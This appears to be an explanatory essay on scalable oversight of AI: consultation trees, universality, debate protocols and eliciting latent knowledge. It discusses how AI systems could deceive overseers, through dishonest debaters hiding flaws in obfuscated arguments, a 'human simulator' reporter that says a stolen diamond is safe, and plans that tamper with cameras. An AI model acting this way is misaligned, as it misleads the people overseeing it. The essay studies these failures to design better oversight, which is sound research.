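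The experiment shows that a tree could carry out a very long calculation reliably even if everyone in it sometimes makes mistakes. It doesn't show that the tree could discover what to calculate, because every call received the winning strategy. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish "execution", which they tested, from "insights" about how to solve a task, and they leave open whether there are important problems that nobody can feasibly divide. In a preliminary experiment, they had models propose ways to split a multiplication of large numbers and vote on the proposals, with promising results. But people have known good ways to split a multiplication for centuries, and the models' training data probably described many of them.

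### Models that choose their own division

*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) defines a model that closely resembles a consultation tree. While working on a problem, the model can write a question between two special markers. This pauses its work and starts a fresh copy, which receives only the question. The copy can ask further questions in the same way. When it returns an answer, the original adds the answer to its notes and continues. If the chain of questions never ends, the model has no defined output, just as Christiano's original HCH has no definite answer when Hugh passes every question on. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes the same scheme as a stack of pages, of which the model reads only the top one. The model writes its own questions under this definition, but it might have learned from examples how to divide a given kind of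 problem.

In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) let existing models decide how to divide the work. They store a long text outside the model and at first show the model little more than the text's length and opening words. The model then writes code that cuts the text into pieces and sends them to copies of itself or to a smaller model. As with the pointers in Ought's trees, a model can pass on a piece without reading it.

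In one test, the answer depends on almost every pair of entries in a list of about 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words). GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 when it read the list directly, 43.9 when it could write code but not consult other models, 58.0 with one level of consultation and 76.0 with three. So most of the improvement at one level came from the code, and the two further levels added another 18 points. A weaker model, Qwen3-Coder, gained much less on this test, and on questions about large collections of code its score fell from 66 without consultation to 44 with three levels. It often made errors in its code, and each additional level gave it more chances to make them.

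These models had to discover how to divide the task, though an obvious way was to label every entry separately and then combine the labels. Even so, on a similar test, the model's first attempt at a division affected its final score. GPT-5 did much better on that test when its instructions included examples of dividing a task, even an unrelated one.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a test that comes closer to separating finding a way to divide a problem from using it. They gave GPT-5.2 long reasoning problems, each made of smaller problems that depend on one another, and let it consult copies of itself either with or without hints about how to divide them. The table shows the percentage of problems it solved.

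| | Mathematics | Chemistry | Computer science | Logic | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 26.0 | 37.0 | 40.4 | 53.6 | 36.6 |
| With code and consultation | 5.6 | 50.0 | 11.0 | 86.7 | 93.0 |
| With code, consultation and hints | 32.0 | 52.0 | 46.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |

In logic and chess the model did very well without hints, though some of the improvement may have come from its ability to run code. In mathematics and computer science, it did much worse when it had to organize the work itself than when it simply answered. With hints, it did slightly better than when answering directly, so a workable division existed and the model had usually failed to find it or use it. Yet mathematics is the subject in which Wentworth was most optimistic about dividing problems. The test was also easier in one respect than matching Ramanujan, since its writers had built the problems out of smaller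 ones, which nobody had done for the theorems in his notebooks.

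## How much it costs to know what a computation knows

Universality would be of little use if people in a tree needed a million times as much computation to work out what a program's heuristics imply as it takes to run the program. When Christiano uses universality to protect HCH from hostile reasoning, he assumes that, for some small constant k, HCH with a budget of kN dominates any computation that HCH with a budget of N could simulate.

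Wei Dai questioned this while discussing the AI theorem prover that reasons like Ramanujan. He thought the tree might need a budget that grows faster than N, or even faster than any fixed power of N. Untangling a convoluted algorithm may be hard, and explaining why it works may require theories that nobody has yet. To understand the prover, for example, the tree might first need a good theory of how to assign probabilities to unproved statements. It would then have to recognise that the prover uses a rough version of this theory to decide where to look for proofs.

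Training usually changes a network in many small steps from a random starting point. Dai also noticed that an overseer who could easily understand everything the network did along the way would in effect be writing a program through small changes. There are probably much faster ways to write a program one understands. So iterated amplification might have less to do with machine learning than it seems, unless training can do more than take small steps or the overseer doesn't need to understand everything.

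### A tenfold overhead and a squared one

Suppose N is a billion consultations, each a call to a language model that costs a thousandth of a cent. The table compares a tree that needs ten times the budget of the computation it dominates with a tree that needs the square of that budget.

| | Overhead of ten | Overhead that squares the budget |
|---|---|---|
| The computation | 10⁹ consultations ($10,000) | 10⁹ consultations ($10,000) |
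| A tree that dominates it | 10¹⁰ ($100,000) | 10¹⁸ ($10 trillion) |
| A tree that dominates that tree | 10¹¹ ($1 million) | 10³⁶ ($10³¹) |

A developer could run several layers of supervision with a tenfold overhead, but nobody would have the resources for even one layer with a squared overhead. The majority vote in Filter would also fail, since its benefit disappears once a check takes about 58 times as much computation as the work it examines.

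Iterated amplification might avoid carrying out some of the consultations explicitly, because each round of training multiplies the size of the tree that the model imitates. If the human asks ten sub-questions each time, it takes about ten rounds to reach a tree of 10¹⁰ consultations and about eighteen to reach 10¹⁸. But the model would have to produce answers in one short run that the tree reaches only after 10¹⁸ consultations. It could do this only if there were shortcuts and training found them.

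The fallback of rejecting whatever the tree can't understand within its budget of kN keeps the overhead at k, but severely limits the size of the computations it can accept. If understanding a computation requires a budget equal to the square of its size, a tree with 10¹⁰ consultations can understand computations only up to a size of about 10⁵, ten thousand times smaller than the billion it was supposed to handle. A competitor who skipped the check could use computations of the full billion.

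### The overheads Christiano hoped for

Christiano aims for three results with low overheads in *Towards formalizing universality* and its comments. A debate should need only one more round than the computation has rounds of alternation, and max-HCH and HCH with advice should need only k times the budget of the tree they dominate.

These budgets leave out the computation needed to search for the advice. If the advice is 1,000 bits long, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possibilities, and the perfect optimizer goes through all of them without using any of the budget. This partly answers Dai's objection, since the optimizer can also discover a new theory of logical uncertainty this way if the theory fits into the advice. But the people in the tree still have to follow the theory and apply it to the program. If the shortest explanation they can follow is much longer than the program, even a perfect search can't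 keep k small. In the practical version, the search also takes computation.

### What debate and HCH can solve in principle

Nobody has proved any of these three results. Existing theorems address a related question, namely which problems a person with limited time could solve with the help of perfectly trained AI systems. Irving and colleagues introduced this approach in 2018 when they proved that ideal debate can solve any problem in PSPACE.

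The judge needs to read little of the debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits of the input and the debate the judge must inspect. Suppose the question is what a circuit outputs, where a circuit is a network of gates that each combine two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob either accepts her list or points to a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs, and the judge checks that gate. If the circuit has a billion gates, the judge reads 33 bits: 30 to see which gate Bob means, two for the gate's inputs and one for its output.

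The debaters can apply the same trick to the judge's own reasoning. Alice writes out the calculation that the judge would have performed, and Bob points to a mistake in it. The judge then only has to read a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length to settle any problem that debate can efficiently decide. But the debaters in this theorem have unlimited computing power, and Alice still has to write out a billion values even though the judge reads only three of them.

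Evan Hubinger extended this kind of analysis to other proposals in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*. He showed that imitative amplification reaches PSPACE if the people in the tree exchange only ordinary questions and answers, a version he calls weak HCH. In a follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, he proved that weak HCH reaches EXP, which contains PSPACE and consists of the problems a computer can solve in exponential time.

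People with little time and short messages could follow a very long computation using a simple method. Suppose someone asks Hugh what a Turing machine has written in a certain square of its tape after a million steps. He can work this out from what was in that square and its two neighbours one step earlier, and where the reading head was. He asks three copies about those squares, and each copy does the same for the step before, so nobody sees more than a few symbols.

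In a literal tree, every step back triples the number of questions, so following the machine for only 20 steps takes about 3.5 billion consultations. The theorem doesn't count these consultations because it assumes a perfectly trained model that answers each question directly and consistently. Hubinger's results therefore show which answers such a model could give, but they put no limit on k.

### Why solving formal problems is not dominance

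A judge in an ideal debate can find out what a program outputs, but universality also requires knowing whether to believe that output. If the rule that predicts water from satellite pictures is a circuit with a billion gates, the judge needs to read only 33 bits to be convinced that it outputs a certain digit of its forecast. But even checking every gate would not show the judge whether there is water, or whether some quantity inside the circuit represents a buried river bed. The tree has to know both of these things as well as the rule does.

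The theorems come closer to universality when the computation can consult a person. Complexity theorists represent the person as an oracle, a black box that answers questions without showing how. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains that the 2018 theorem about debate still holds with an oracle, while the best-known theorem about proofs by a single untrusted system does not. So the outcome of a debate could depend on a question such as "which of these two explanations of the rule's success is more plausible?" But the theorem assumes the oracle's answers are true. If people consistently find the wrong explanation more plausible, perfect debaters will lead the judge to the wrong answer.

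A judge may also get the right answer and still know less than the debaters. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) considers debaters who argue honestly about the question but use what they write to pursue another objective, such as disclosing information they shouldn't. Most results about debate concern whether the judge can reach the correct verdict. A universal judge would also have to know about the other objective, because the debaters know about it.

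### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Real debaters have limited power, which mattered in practice. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates with human judges and debaters. They fixed several problems with the rules but found one they couldn't fix. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They write in their summary, reproduced in BlueDot Narrated's audio edition, *Debate Update*, that this may be an "important quantitative limitation" for both debate and iterated amplification.

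Suppose Alice claims in a debate that 8,051 is prime. If it isn't, it must have a factor between 2 and 89, because 90 × 90 is more than 8,051. Alice divides this range into eleven intervals (2 to 9, 10 to 17 and so on) and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows she is wrong. If 8,051 were prime, dividing 2⁸⁰⁵⁰ by it would leave a remainder of 1, and Bob has calculated that it doesn't. But he doesn't learn the factors from this calculation. If he has to guess which interval to challenge, he has one chance in eleven of picking the last one, which contains the factor 83. Otherwise Alice's claim about the interval he picks is true, and she wins the debate.

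Bob can try all 88 possible factors of a number this small, but he can't do that for RSA-2048. Alice can divide the range of possible factors into ten intervals, then divide the one Bob challenges into ten more, and so on for about 300 rounds. Both debaters can quickly check that RSA-2048 is composite, but neither can find a factor. Bob's chance of guessing the right interval every time is about one in 10³⁰⁰.

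The judge can't solve this by siding with Bob whenever he says there is an error somewhere, because Alice would make the same argument about a real prime of the same size, and a dishonest Bob could make the same complaint. The judge could test whether the number is prime herself, but most disputes have no such test. For example, a debater may be confident that a long argument about economics is wrong only because similar arguments have failed before.

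Iterated amplification has the same weakness. Suppose Hugh asks a model whether each of the ten intervals contains a factor. The model can't find one in any of them, so it may reasonably answer "probably not" each time. If Hugh treats these answers as facts, he concludes that the number is prime, although the model knows it isn't.

An obfuscated argument therefore leaves the judge or the tree knowing less than the system under examination, which universality is supposed to rule out. It also increases the overhead. Bob could in principle find the factor by searching long enough, but for a number this large the search would take more than any constant multiple of the effort Alice put into her argument.

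### Debates that the honest side can afford

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) require debate to be "doubly efficient", which means that the honest debater needs only polynomial time to win and the judge needs much less, even if the dishonest debater has unlimited time.

Alice has to write out her whole argument in steps that a person could check. Bob points to one step, and the judge looks only at that step. Bob can find an error by reading the argument from beginning to end, so Alice can't hide it in a part that neither of them has worked out. To stop the debaters from changing their stories, the rules allow cross-examination, in which separate copies of a debater answer questions without seeing each other's answers. The honest debater's work is roughly proportional to the number of steps, but the number of human judgements doesn't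 grow with the number of steps.

People often disagree, so the researchers also consider steps where the correct answer is a probability. In their example, a model reviews the literature on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out a study and predicts that 75% of human raters would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob challenges this prediction, the judge polls raters, and Alice wins if close to 75% of them find one.

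This requires that small errors in judgement don't add up. Suppose the conclusion depends on 1,000 steps all being right. If people's chance of accepting each step drops from 100% to 99.9%, the chance that all the steps hold drops to about 37%. The theorem measures this sensitivity with a number K, the largest possible ratio of the change in the final probability to the change in the individual judgements. In this example K is at least 632, since a change of 0.001 in each judgement changes the final probability by about 0.632.

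The judge needs a number of human judgements proportional to K². The method saves effort only if K is much smaller than the square root of the number of steps, which is about 32 here. For a fixed K, the number of judgements is constant but not necessarily small. Even when K is 1, the published protocol has the judge collect around 20 million samples for the disputed step. Such constants are usually chosen to simplify a proof rather than to make a method efficient, and a computer-checked version of the proof uses different ones.

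A more basic limitation is that a person must be able, in principle, to check the whole argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* distinguishes the version of an argument that an AI system can judge from the version that people can judge. The human version may be too long for the AI to write down even when the AI's version is short. For example, if the AI's version has 10,000 steps and the length of the human version is the cube of that number, the human version has a trillion steps. Dai's worry applies here too, because the debate takes little work only after someone has done the work of translating the AI's reasoning into terms people understand.

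### Putting probabilities on doubtful steps

A later protocol avoids writing everything out. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the two debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, splits claims into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, doesn't have to find her mistake and only has to say how likely each claim is to be true. A debate goes like this:

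1. Alice answers the original question, and Bob gives a probability for the answer "yes". Alice gets a small reward to the extent that he agrees with her.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true together. If these imply a different probability for the current claim, Alice gains points in proportion to the difference, provided that she named the right direction. If she named the wrong direction, she loses points.
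4. Alice chooses one of the subclaims, and they repeat the process with it. In the last round, a human judgement takes the place of Bob's new probabilities.

Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime. She splits the possible factors into ten intervals and claims that each contains no factor. Bob knows that one interval contains a factor but not which, so he gives each of the ten claims a probability of 90%. He also says that they can't all be true, which agrees with his initial probability of zero for "prime". Alice now has to show that one of his probabilities is wrong. If she picks an interval at random and says that his 90% is too low, she is right nine times in ten, and the true value is 0.1 above his probability. One time in ten she is wrong, and the true value is 0.9 below it. Her average gain is zero, because 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.1 × 0.9 are equal. She can do better than this on average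 only if she knows where the factor is, and then she could have found the flaw in her own argument.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a dishonest Alice can't do well against the best Bob of moderate size, even if she uses obfuscated arguments. They also prove that an honest Alice can earn a certain minimum reward against any Bob if she can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is stable. Stability means that if each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance, where ρ is a fixed number.

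For example, suppose two thirds of all studies find that a drug works, and Alice claims that a majority do. To overturn her claim, someone would have to discredit a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. If each favourable study has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that the majority disappears is at most four times that, or 20%, even if the errors are correlated, so ρ is 4. An argument that fails if any one of its ten steps fails is less stable, with a ρ of 10.

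Bob's work grows in proportion to q × 8^q, where q is the number of subclaims at each split, because he must consider every combination of true and false subclaims. The number of debates needed to provide much training signal grows as ρ raised to the number of rounds. The table gives these factors for five-round debates, leaving out other constants.

| Structure of each step | q | ρ | 8^q | Debates (ρ⁵) |
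|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three pieces of evidence, of which any two are enough | 3 | 1.5 | 512 | about 8 |
| Three steps that must all be right | 3 | 3 | 512 | 243 |
| Ten steps that must all be right | 10 | 10 | about 1 billion | 100,000 |

So Bob's effort is comparable to Alice's only in that, with q fixed, the ratio between them doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Splitting every claim into ten parts could still take him about a billion times as much effort as Alice.

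Alice may also know a correct argument that is unstable, in which case she loses the debate. A long mathematical proof can easily be unstable, since one false step ruins it. The researchers accept this because the protocol can't distinguish a correct but unstable argument from a false one. They suggest that debaters could support mathematical subclaims with computer-checked proofs and use the new protocol for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. This is a milder form of the fallback in which the tree rejects whatever it can't understand. It similarly loses delicate but correct reasoning, although an overseer can at least ask for a more robust argument for the same conclusion.

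An earlier preprint of the proof defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, which made the main theorem wrong. Three researchers who later became co-authors found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 version uses the overall probability of each subclaim instead.

The theorem also doesn't show how to find Bob. The proof builds him step by step, correcting his probabilities wherever Alice could tell them from the truth, and each correction requires the true answers. The researchers point out that nobody could run this procedure, because finding those answers could take exponential time. The proof shows only that a suitable Bob of limited size exists, so training would have to find him some other way. The researchers recommend updating Bob several times for every update to Alice, so that Alice always learns from debates against a well-prepared opponent.

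### Checking a single system

Debate also needs an honest opponent of about the same ability. Chen and colleagues doubt that developers can count on having one, and ask whether a judge could check a single AI system without any debate. In general a judge can't, because Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved that this is impossible for some computations that consult an oracle. If a result depends on a billion human judgements and changing any one of them could reverse it, a judge without a second debater to point out the error has to check them all.

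But the judge can do much better if the computation is robust, meaning its result stays the same when a small share of the human judgements change. Suppose a system would have to falsify more than 1% of the answers to prove a false result. If the judge checks 300 answers at random, the chance of catching at least one false answer is about 95%, whether there are a million answers or a billion. The system also has to prove that it asked the right questions and that the result follows from the answers. Most of the technical work in the paper makes this possible.

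Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural requirement because people make mistakes anyway. Developers could often achieve it by rewording a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. K, ρ and robustness all measure how much a result depends on individual judgements, and in all three settings oversight takes more work as this dependence grows. A consultation tree has the same problem if a mistake by one copy far below Hugh can change his answer to the original question.

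### A constant overhead without understanding

The proof about prover-estimator debate contains something quite close to Christiano's formula, although its authors don't draw the comparison. They show that Bob's probabilities can be indistinguishable from the truth for Alice. Let f be any quick test that Alice can apply to a claim and to Bob's probabilities, with f = 1 if the claim passes and f = 0 if it doesn't. Let X be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and let b be Bob's probability for it. Then, on average over all the claims that come up,

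|𝔼[f × X] − 𝔼[f × b]| < δ

where δ is as small as we like. For example, let f pick out the claims where Alice is confident and Bob is not. If these make up 20% of all claims and δ is 0.01, then the share of them that are true differs from Bob's average probability by less than 0.01 / 0.2, or 5 percentage points. So Alice's confidence tells us hardly anything on average that Bob hasn't already taken into account.

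Christiano's formula is the same requirement, with Φ replacing the test f and the observer's expectations replacing the average over claims. For single yes-or-no claims, the number of times Bob has to consult Alice is proportional to 1/δ², so making δ ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many consultations. The number doesn't depend on how complex Alice is, which is the kind of constant overhead that Christiano hoped for and Dai doubted.

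However, Bob achieves it without understanding Alice. He is a circuit that consults her repeatedly and combines the results, and he may not know why his probabilities are right. The guarantee covers only the claims that come up in debates and the tests that Alice can run with little computation. It doesn't cover beliefs that someone could ascribe to Alice only by studying her inner workings. A consultation tree has to know those beliefs too and be able to state them, and Dai's objection was about the resources this requires.

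## What a trained network knows and a tree of humans does not

Christiano's later work gives a reason to doubt that a tree of humans could know everything a trained network knows. Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly adjusts a network's weights in whatever direction improves its predictions, and nobody has to understand the adjustments. People in a consultation tree, however well they cooperate, can use only ideas that at least one of them can think of or follow. The network may therefore acquire knowledge that no person has and that no feasible amount of discussion would produce.

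*Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* illustrates this with a world that has machine learning but not Newton's mechanics. People there record the positions of the planets over a few hundred days and train a network that predicts them accurately many days ahead. They still have no theory of gravity. The network may have learned something equivalent to the planets' masses, since masses help to predict positions, but its training does not reward outputting them.

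### Knowledge that nobody can check

In June 2020, Christiano began to call such knowledge "inaccessible information". Information is accessible if people can check it, or if the simplest model that gets the checkable answers right also provides it. Suppose a model predicts what an employee will say in meetings. People can compare its predictions with what she says. The model may predict well because it tracks what she thinks of her manager. But nobody can check a report of those thoughts, and a model that has learned only to predict speech is unlikely to produce one.

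It is hard to train the model to report her thoughts. People can reward plausible, consistent answers, but a model that understands people well can work out which answer its trainers would find most convincing. Giving that answer earns at least as much reward as honesty, and may be easier to learn because the model already predicts what people say.

In 2019, Christiano hoped that people in a tree could interpret any learned program by careful Bayesian reasoning. He later concluded that amplification and debate probably could not keep advanced AI systems safe on their own, because eventually some inaccessible knowledge would not come up anywhere in the tree. But he thought every known approach had this problem, and he still considered iterated amplification the best concrete plan.

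### Searching for notes that explain the data

A month later, in *Learning the prior*, Christiano (2020) proposed a way to give people what a network learns from data. He called inaccessible information "one of the largest remaining conceptual obstacles for amplification/debate" and thought the new method might remove it.

The method starts with a set D of questions with known answers and a set D* of new questions. Developers usually train a network on D and apply it to D*. If several rules fit D equally well, which one the network learns depends on technical details of the training, not on what a sensible person would believe after studying the data. But D may contain billions of examples, too many for a person to study.

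Christiano's solution is to search for a set of notes, Z, that would help people predict the answers in D. The notes may contain facts, rules of thumb and estimates. People make two kinds of judgement about them: how plausible the notes are in themselves, and how likely an answer y to a question x would be if the notes were true. The search looks for the notes with the highest score:

log Prior(Z) + the sum of log P(y | x, Z) over all pairs (x, y) in D

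The people then use the winning notes to answer the questions in D*. Nobody has to look at more than one example at a time. The search needs a huge number of judgements, so models learn to imitate the people who make them.

This resembles Christiano's earlier proposal to have a perfect search find the best advice for a tree, in which people scored the advice by how useful it seemed. But here most of the score comes from how well the notes predict known answers, so notes can be chosen even if nobody would have thought of them.

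### Two breeds of dog

Beth Barnes's *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* explains the method with photographs of dogs. All the huskies in the labelled set are standing on snow, but some in the new set are on grass. A network may learn to label any picture with a lot of white pixels at the bottom as a husky. People would find it much more plausible that "husky" means a kind of dog, so notes that describe a large, fluffy, wolf-like dog score higher than notes about snow.

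People already know what huskies look like, so a harder case better shows what the search could add. Suppose two breeds differ only in the direction the fur grows on their ears, and nobody has noticed. There are 1,000 labelled photographs, and nearly all the dogs of one breed are on snow. The table compares three possible sets of notes. With either of the first two, people give the correct label a probability of 99% on 990 photographs and 1% on the other ten. Logarithms are base 10.

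| Notes | Plausibility before seeing the data | Log of plausibility | Log probability of the labels | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Look at the fur on the ears" | 1 in a million | −6 | −24.3 | −30.3 |
| "Look for snow" | 1 in 10 billion | −10 | −24.3 | −34.3 |
| "There is no visible difference" | about 1 | 0 | −301 | −301 |

The notes about ears are the best explanation by a wide margin. People initially thought it far more likely that there was no visible difference, but then the labels would be an enormous coincidence. Snow predicts the labels just as well as ears do, but people find it a less plausible way to define a breed. When they later see one of these dogs on grass, they label it correctly using the ear difference found in the data.

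### Why the notes may not work

Finding the right notes may be much harder than training a network. If the notes contain 20 words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10⁸⁰ possibilities, and a search over text can't use gradient descent directly. Barnes suggests letting people propose hypotheses about what the breeds look like and training a model to imitate how they explore.

The difference between the breeds may also be impossible to describe in a reasonable number of words. It might consist of thousands of faint variations in fur texture, none of which means much alone. People often recognise things by sight that they can't describe, and it is even less clear what notes would teach someone everything a network has learned about how proteins fold.

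Christiano's first answer was to make the notes enormous. They could fill a library, and people could use amplification or debate to find the relevant passages. Even a library too long to write down might be manageable if another model could supply any part of it on request. He later said in the comments on his post that he had moved away from this idea. He thought the notes would have to look "quite a lot like the weights of a neural network" to be competitive, and he worried that the method might in some sense only restate the original problem.

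Barnes describes notes that consist of a neural network with labels on its parts, such as "this neuron detects dog ears". These notes would help a person who couldn't recognise the features unaided. For example, a blind person who had to identify dogs from text alone would otherwise need instructions for calculating edges and shapes from individual pixels. With the labelled network, they could read off whether it had detected floppy ears or a fluffy coat.

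But the labels may be wrong. If someone mislabels the part that detects snow as "detects huskies", the network predicts the training data just as well. People could reject this label if they saw that snow alone activates that part, without ears or a tail. They would need to understand the other parts well enough to notice the inconsistency.

Microscope AI, a proposal to train a network, study what it has learned and use that knowledge without running the network on real tasks, faces a similar difficulty. It extracts an understandable description from a trained network, while Christiano's method searches for one directly. Barnes points out that both methods require that there be a description people can understand that contains everything the network knows.

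The models that imitate people's judgements may also fail in rare cases. In the comments on *Learning the prior*, Daniel Kokotajlo suggested that a model might give catastrophic answers so rarely that it would probably give none in training. If the probability is one in 10,000 for each question, the model has about a 90% chance of getting through 1,000 training questions without a catastrophic answer, and about a 63% chance of giving at least one over the next 10,000. Christiano agreed that his method guarantees only good average performance, but replied that without it the overseers wouldn't know which answers were bad, so adversarial training couldn't help them.

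### The diamond and the camera

In 2021 ARC focused its research on a narrower problem. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that controls the many locks and machines of a vault holding a diamond. A network called the predictor receives a proposed plan and some video from a camera in the vault, and predicts what the camera will show if the system carries out the plan. People judge whether the predicted video looks good, and the system searches for plans they would approve.

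Some of these plans may replace the diamond with a fake or make the camera show an old picture. The video then looks perfect even though the diamond is gone. But the predictor could forecast that video only because something in its calculations represented the fake or the tampering. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting the predictor to report this information.

The obvious approach is to add a part to the predictor, called the reporter, that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions in English. People can train the reporter on simple plans where they are sure what happened, and hope it also answers honestly about plans they can't follow.

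Two very different reporters would pass this training. One, the direct translator, finds the part of the predictor's calculations that represents the diamond and reports where the diamond is. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator can search those points for the diamond and check whether it is in the vault, a thief's bag or somewhere else.

The other reporter, the human simulator, predicts what a person would believe after watching the predicted video and gives that as its answer. In training, the people are always right, so both reporters give the same answers. When a plan makes the diamond look safe on camera although it is gone, the translator answers that it is gone and the simulator answers that it is safe. If the people made even one mistake in training, the simulator would score better, because it would make the same mistake.

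The human simulator is the best-known counterexample to simple solutions to ELK. It is also a version of Christiano's earlier worry that a model might learn to give whatever answer its trainers would believe, but here it is clear what would make an answer correct, because everyone understands what it means for a diamond to be in a room.

### Why better-informed judges might not be enough

People who knew more could label harder cases correctly, and a reporter that simulated ordinary people would get those cases wrong. Christiano and colleagues consider three ways to give people the extra knowledge, and for each they look for a dishonest reporter that would still pass.

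A person can operate the vault and try to fool the others. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that people could find. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and uses 9. An observer checks for 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them and concludes that the camera is working. The operator knows it isn't and supplies the correct label. But a reporter can still pass by simulating a person who checks all one hundred weaknesses. It would fail only later, when a plan used a weakness that depended on physics nobody knew.

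A more ambitious way, which involves consultation trees, is to use AI assistants to help people learn what the predictor knows. Debate and iterated amplification could train the assistants, and Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that both methods work as well as possible. Even then, they write, "we believe they still don't address ELK".

Their reason is that gradient descent may be a cheaper way to learn than science, by which they mean all the ordinary ways people improve their understanding. They compare a more powerful future version of AlphaFold with a model that can explain why each protein folds as it does. The second model could easily cost much more to train. Suppose the vault's predictor costs $10 million to train, and assistants able to teach people everything it knows would cost $1 billion. Developers who can spend only a little more than $10 million would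 get assistants that understand part of what the predictor knows, and a reporter could simulate people with that partial understanding. *Prizes for ELK proposals* also describes this gap between what gradient descent could learn and what a process that people can follow could learn with similar computing resources.

This counterexample describes a possible failure, which Christiano and colleagues call plausible. They admit that someone might yet show that groups of people can learn anything gradient descent can. A proof that consultation trees are universal with a small constant overhead would do much to show this, if the computation that the trees had to dominate included the network's training. But nobody has such a proof, and in his 2019 argument for universality, Christiano assumed that a search had already found the program and that people only had to interpret it.

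The remaining way is to search for the best notes, as *Learning the prior* does to find knowledge that discussion would miss. But the best notes may not mention diamonds. They might describe the vault entirely in terms of unfamiliar quantities that predict the video extremely well. People who followed the notes could predict every pixel and still be unable to say whether the diamond was there.

Christiano and colleagues compare this to receiving the code of a simulation that contains our whole world. People might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover the code themselves. But if they could run it and watch themselves walk around, they might find the connection between the code and everyday objects in a few years, and it might be obvious when they had. This is the bridging hypothesis again. Christiano and colleagues would like to show that a team of people, or a debate or amplification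 tree, could find the connection for any predictor given enough time. They do not expect anyone to have that much time in practice, so they look for a training method that would produce the right reporter directly.

### What ELK keeps from universality

ELK and ascription universality are both meant to prevent a computation from having an advantage over its overseers by knowing something they don't. They differ in how much of the computation's knowledge the overseers must have.

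| | Ascription universality | Eliciting latent knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Whose knowledge matters | any computation | a network trained by gradient descent |
| Who reports it | a tree, a debate or a similar system | a reporter attached to the network |
| Which questions count | every bounded quantity | questions people understand that have a clear answer |
| When the answers are good enough | an observer would trust them whatever else she learned about the two reasoners' beliefs | the network does not clearly know that another answer is better |
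| Cost allowed | slightly more than the computation | slightly more than ordinary training |

The restriction to clear questions weakens the requirement considerably. Suppose someone asks Bob for a number between 1 and 10 and he says 7. Tiny machines in his brain have influenced his choice in a way that looks random to everyone else. Christiano and colleagues would accept "it was random" as an explanation, because people don't expect a better one. A program that knew about the machines would know more than a tree that gave this answer, so the tree would not dominate it. But if Bob says that Paris is the capital of France because a machine has replaced part of his brain and is producing his answers, "he learned it at school" would be a wrong explanation.

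ELK doesn't require the reporter to teach people new concepts either. If people believe that bad air causes influenza and the network knows about viruses, the reporter doesn't have to explain viruses. People overseeing the vault only need to know that the camera's picture no longer shows what is in the room, not how a plan tampered with the camera.

Christiano and colleagues think this may be enough for safety, because keeping people safe and free to decide their own future rarely depends on borderline questions. They think that if it has become unclear whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong.

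Christiano and his co-authors have no formal definition of what it means for a network to know something. Instead, they list signs that together make a strong case that it does: the question is about something real whose effects people roughly understand, the network understands the words in the question, and some feature of its calculations varies with the fact in question, which improves its predictions. These signs serve partly the same purpose as the word "reasonable" in Christiano's definition of universality. He and his co-authors avoid disputed cases by considering only failures that everyone would recognise, such as when a network has predicted the theft of the diamond but reports that the diamond is safe.

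### Trying to make honesty the easier solution

If both reporters give the same answers in training, more training examples of the same kind can't separate them. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider penalties that might lead training to produce the translator.

A penalty for complexity might help because the simulator has to contain a model of how people think, while the translator needs only a dictionary between the predictor's concepts and ours. But the dictionary may grow as the predictor becomes larger and stranger, while the model of a person stays the same size, so the simulator would be simpler for a large enough predictor. A penalty for slow answers has the same weakness, though the counterexample is less certain because the translator can reuse conclusions the predictor has already reached, so it might be faster than the simulator on sufficiently difficult questions.

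People could also compare a reporter's answers about similar situations. Suppose a thief tampers with the camera in two nearly identical cases and leaves a visible scratch in only one. A reporter that mentions tampering only in the case with the scratch is probably simulating people. But a more sophisticated reporter could predict which comparisons people would make and invent answers that pass them all.

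ARC later invited proposals for solving ELK, and its *ELK prize results* describe the idea of rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. A human simulator gives the same answer whenever the video looks the same, while an honest reporter's answers may differ. However, a simulator could vary its answers without being any more honest, by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among the stories that a person would consider compatible with the video.

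Christiano and colleagues want a method that works in every case they can imagine, and none of these penalties does. In 2021 Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that it was possible to solve ELK by this standard. If the researchers had to control a powerful system with little preparation, they would train many reporters with different penalties and data, and reject a plan if any of them reported tampering. There is no reason to expect a reporter that merely simulates people to report tampering when people wouldn't, so even one report would be worth taking seriously.

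They would also use debate and amplification to help people label difficult cases. So in this later work, trees of humans would still help catch some dishonest reporters, but they wouldn't have to know everything the predictor knows.

### Asking why an answer is consistent

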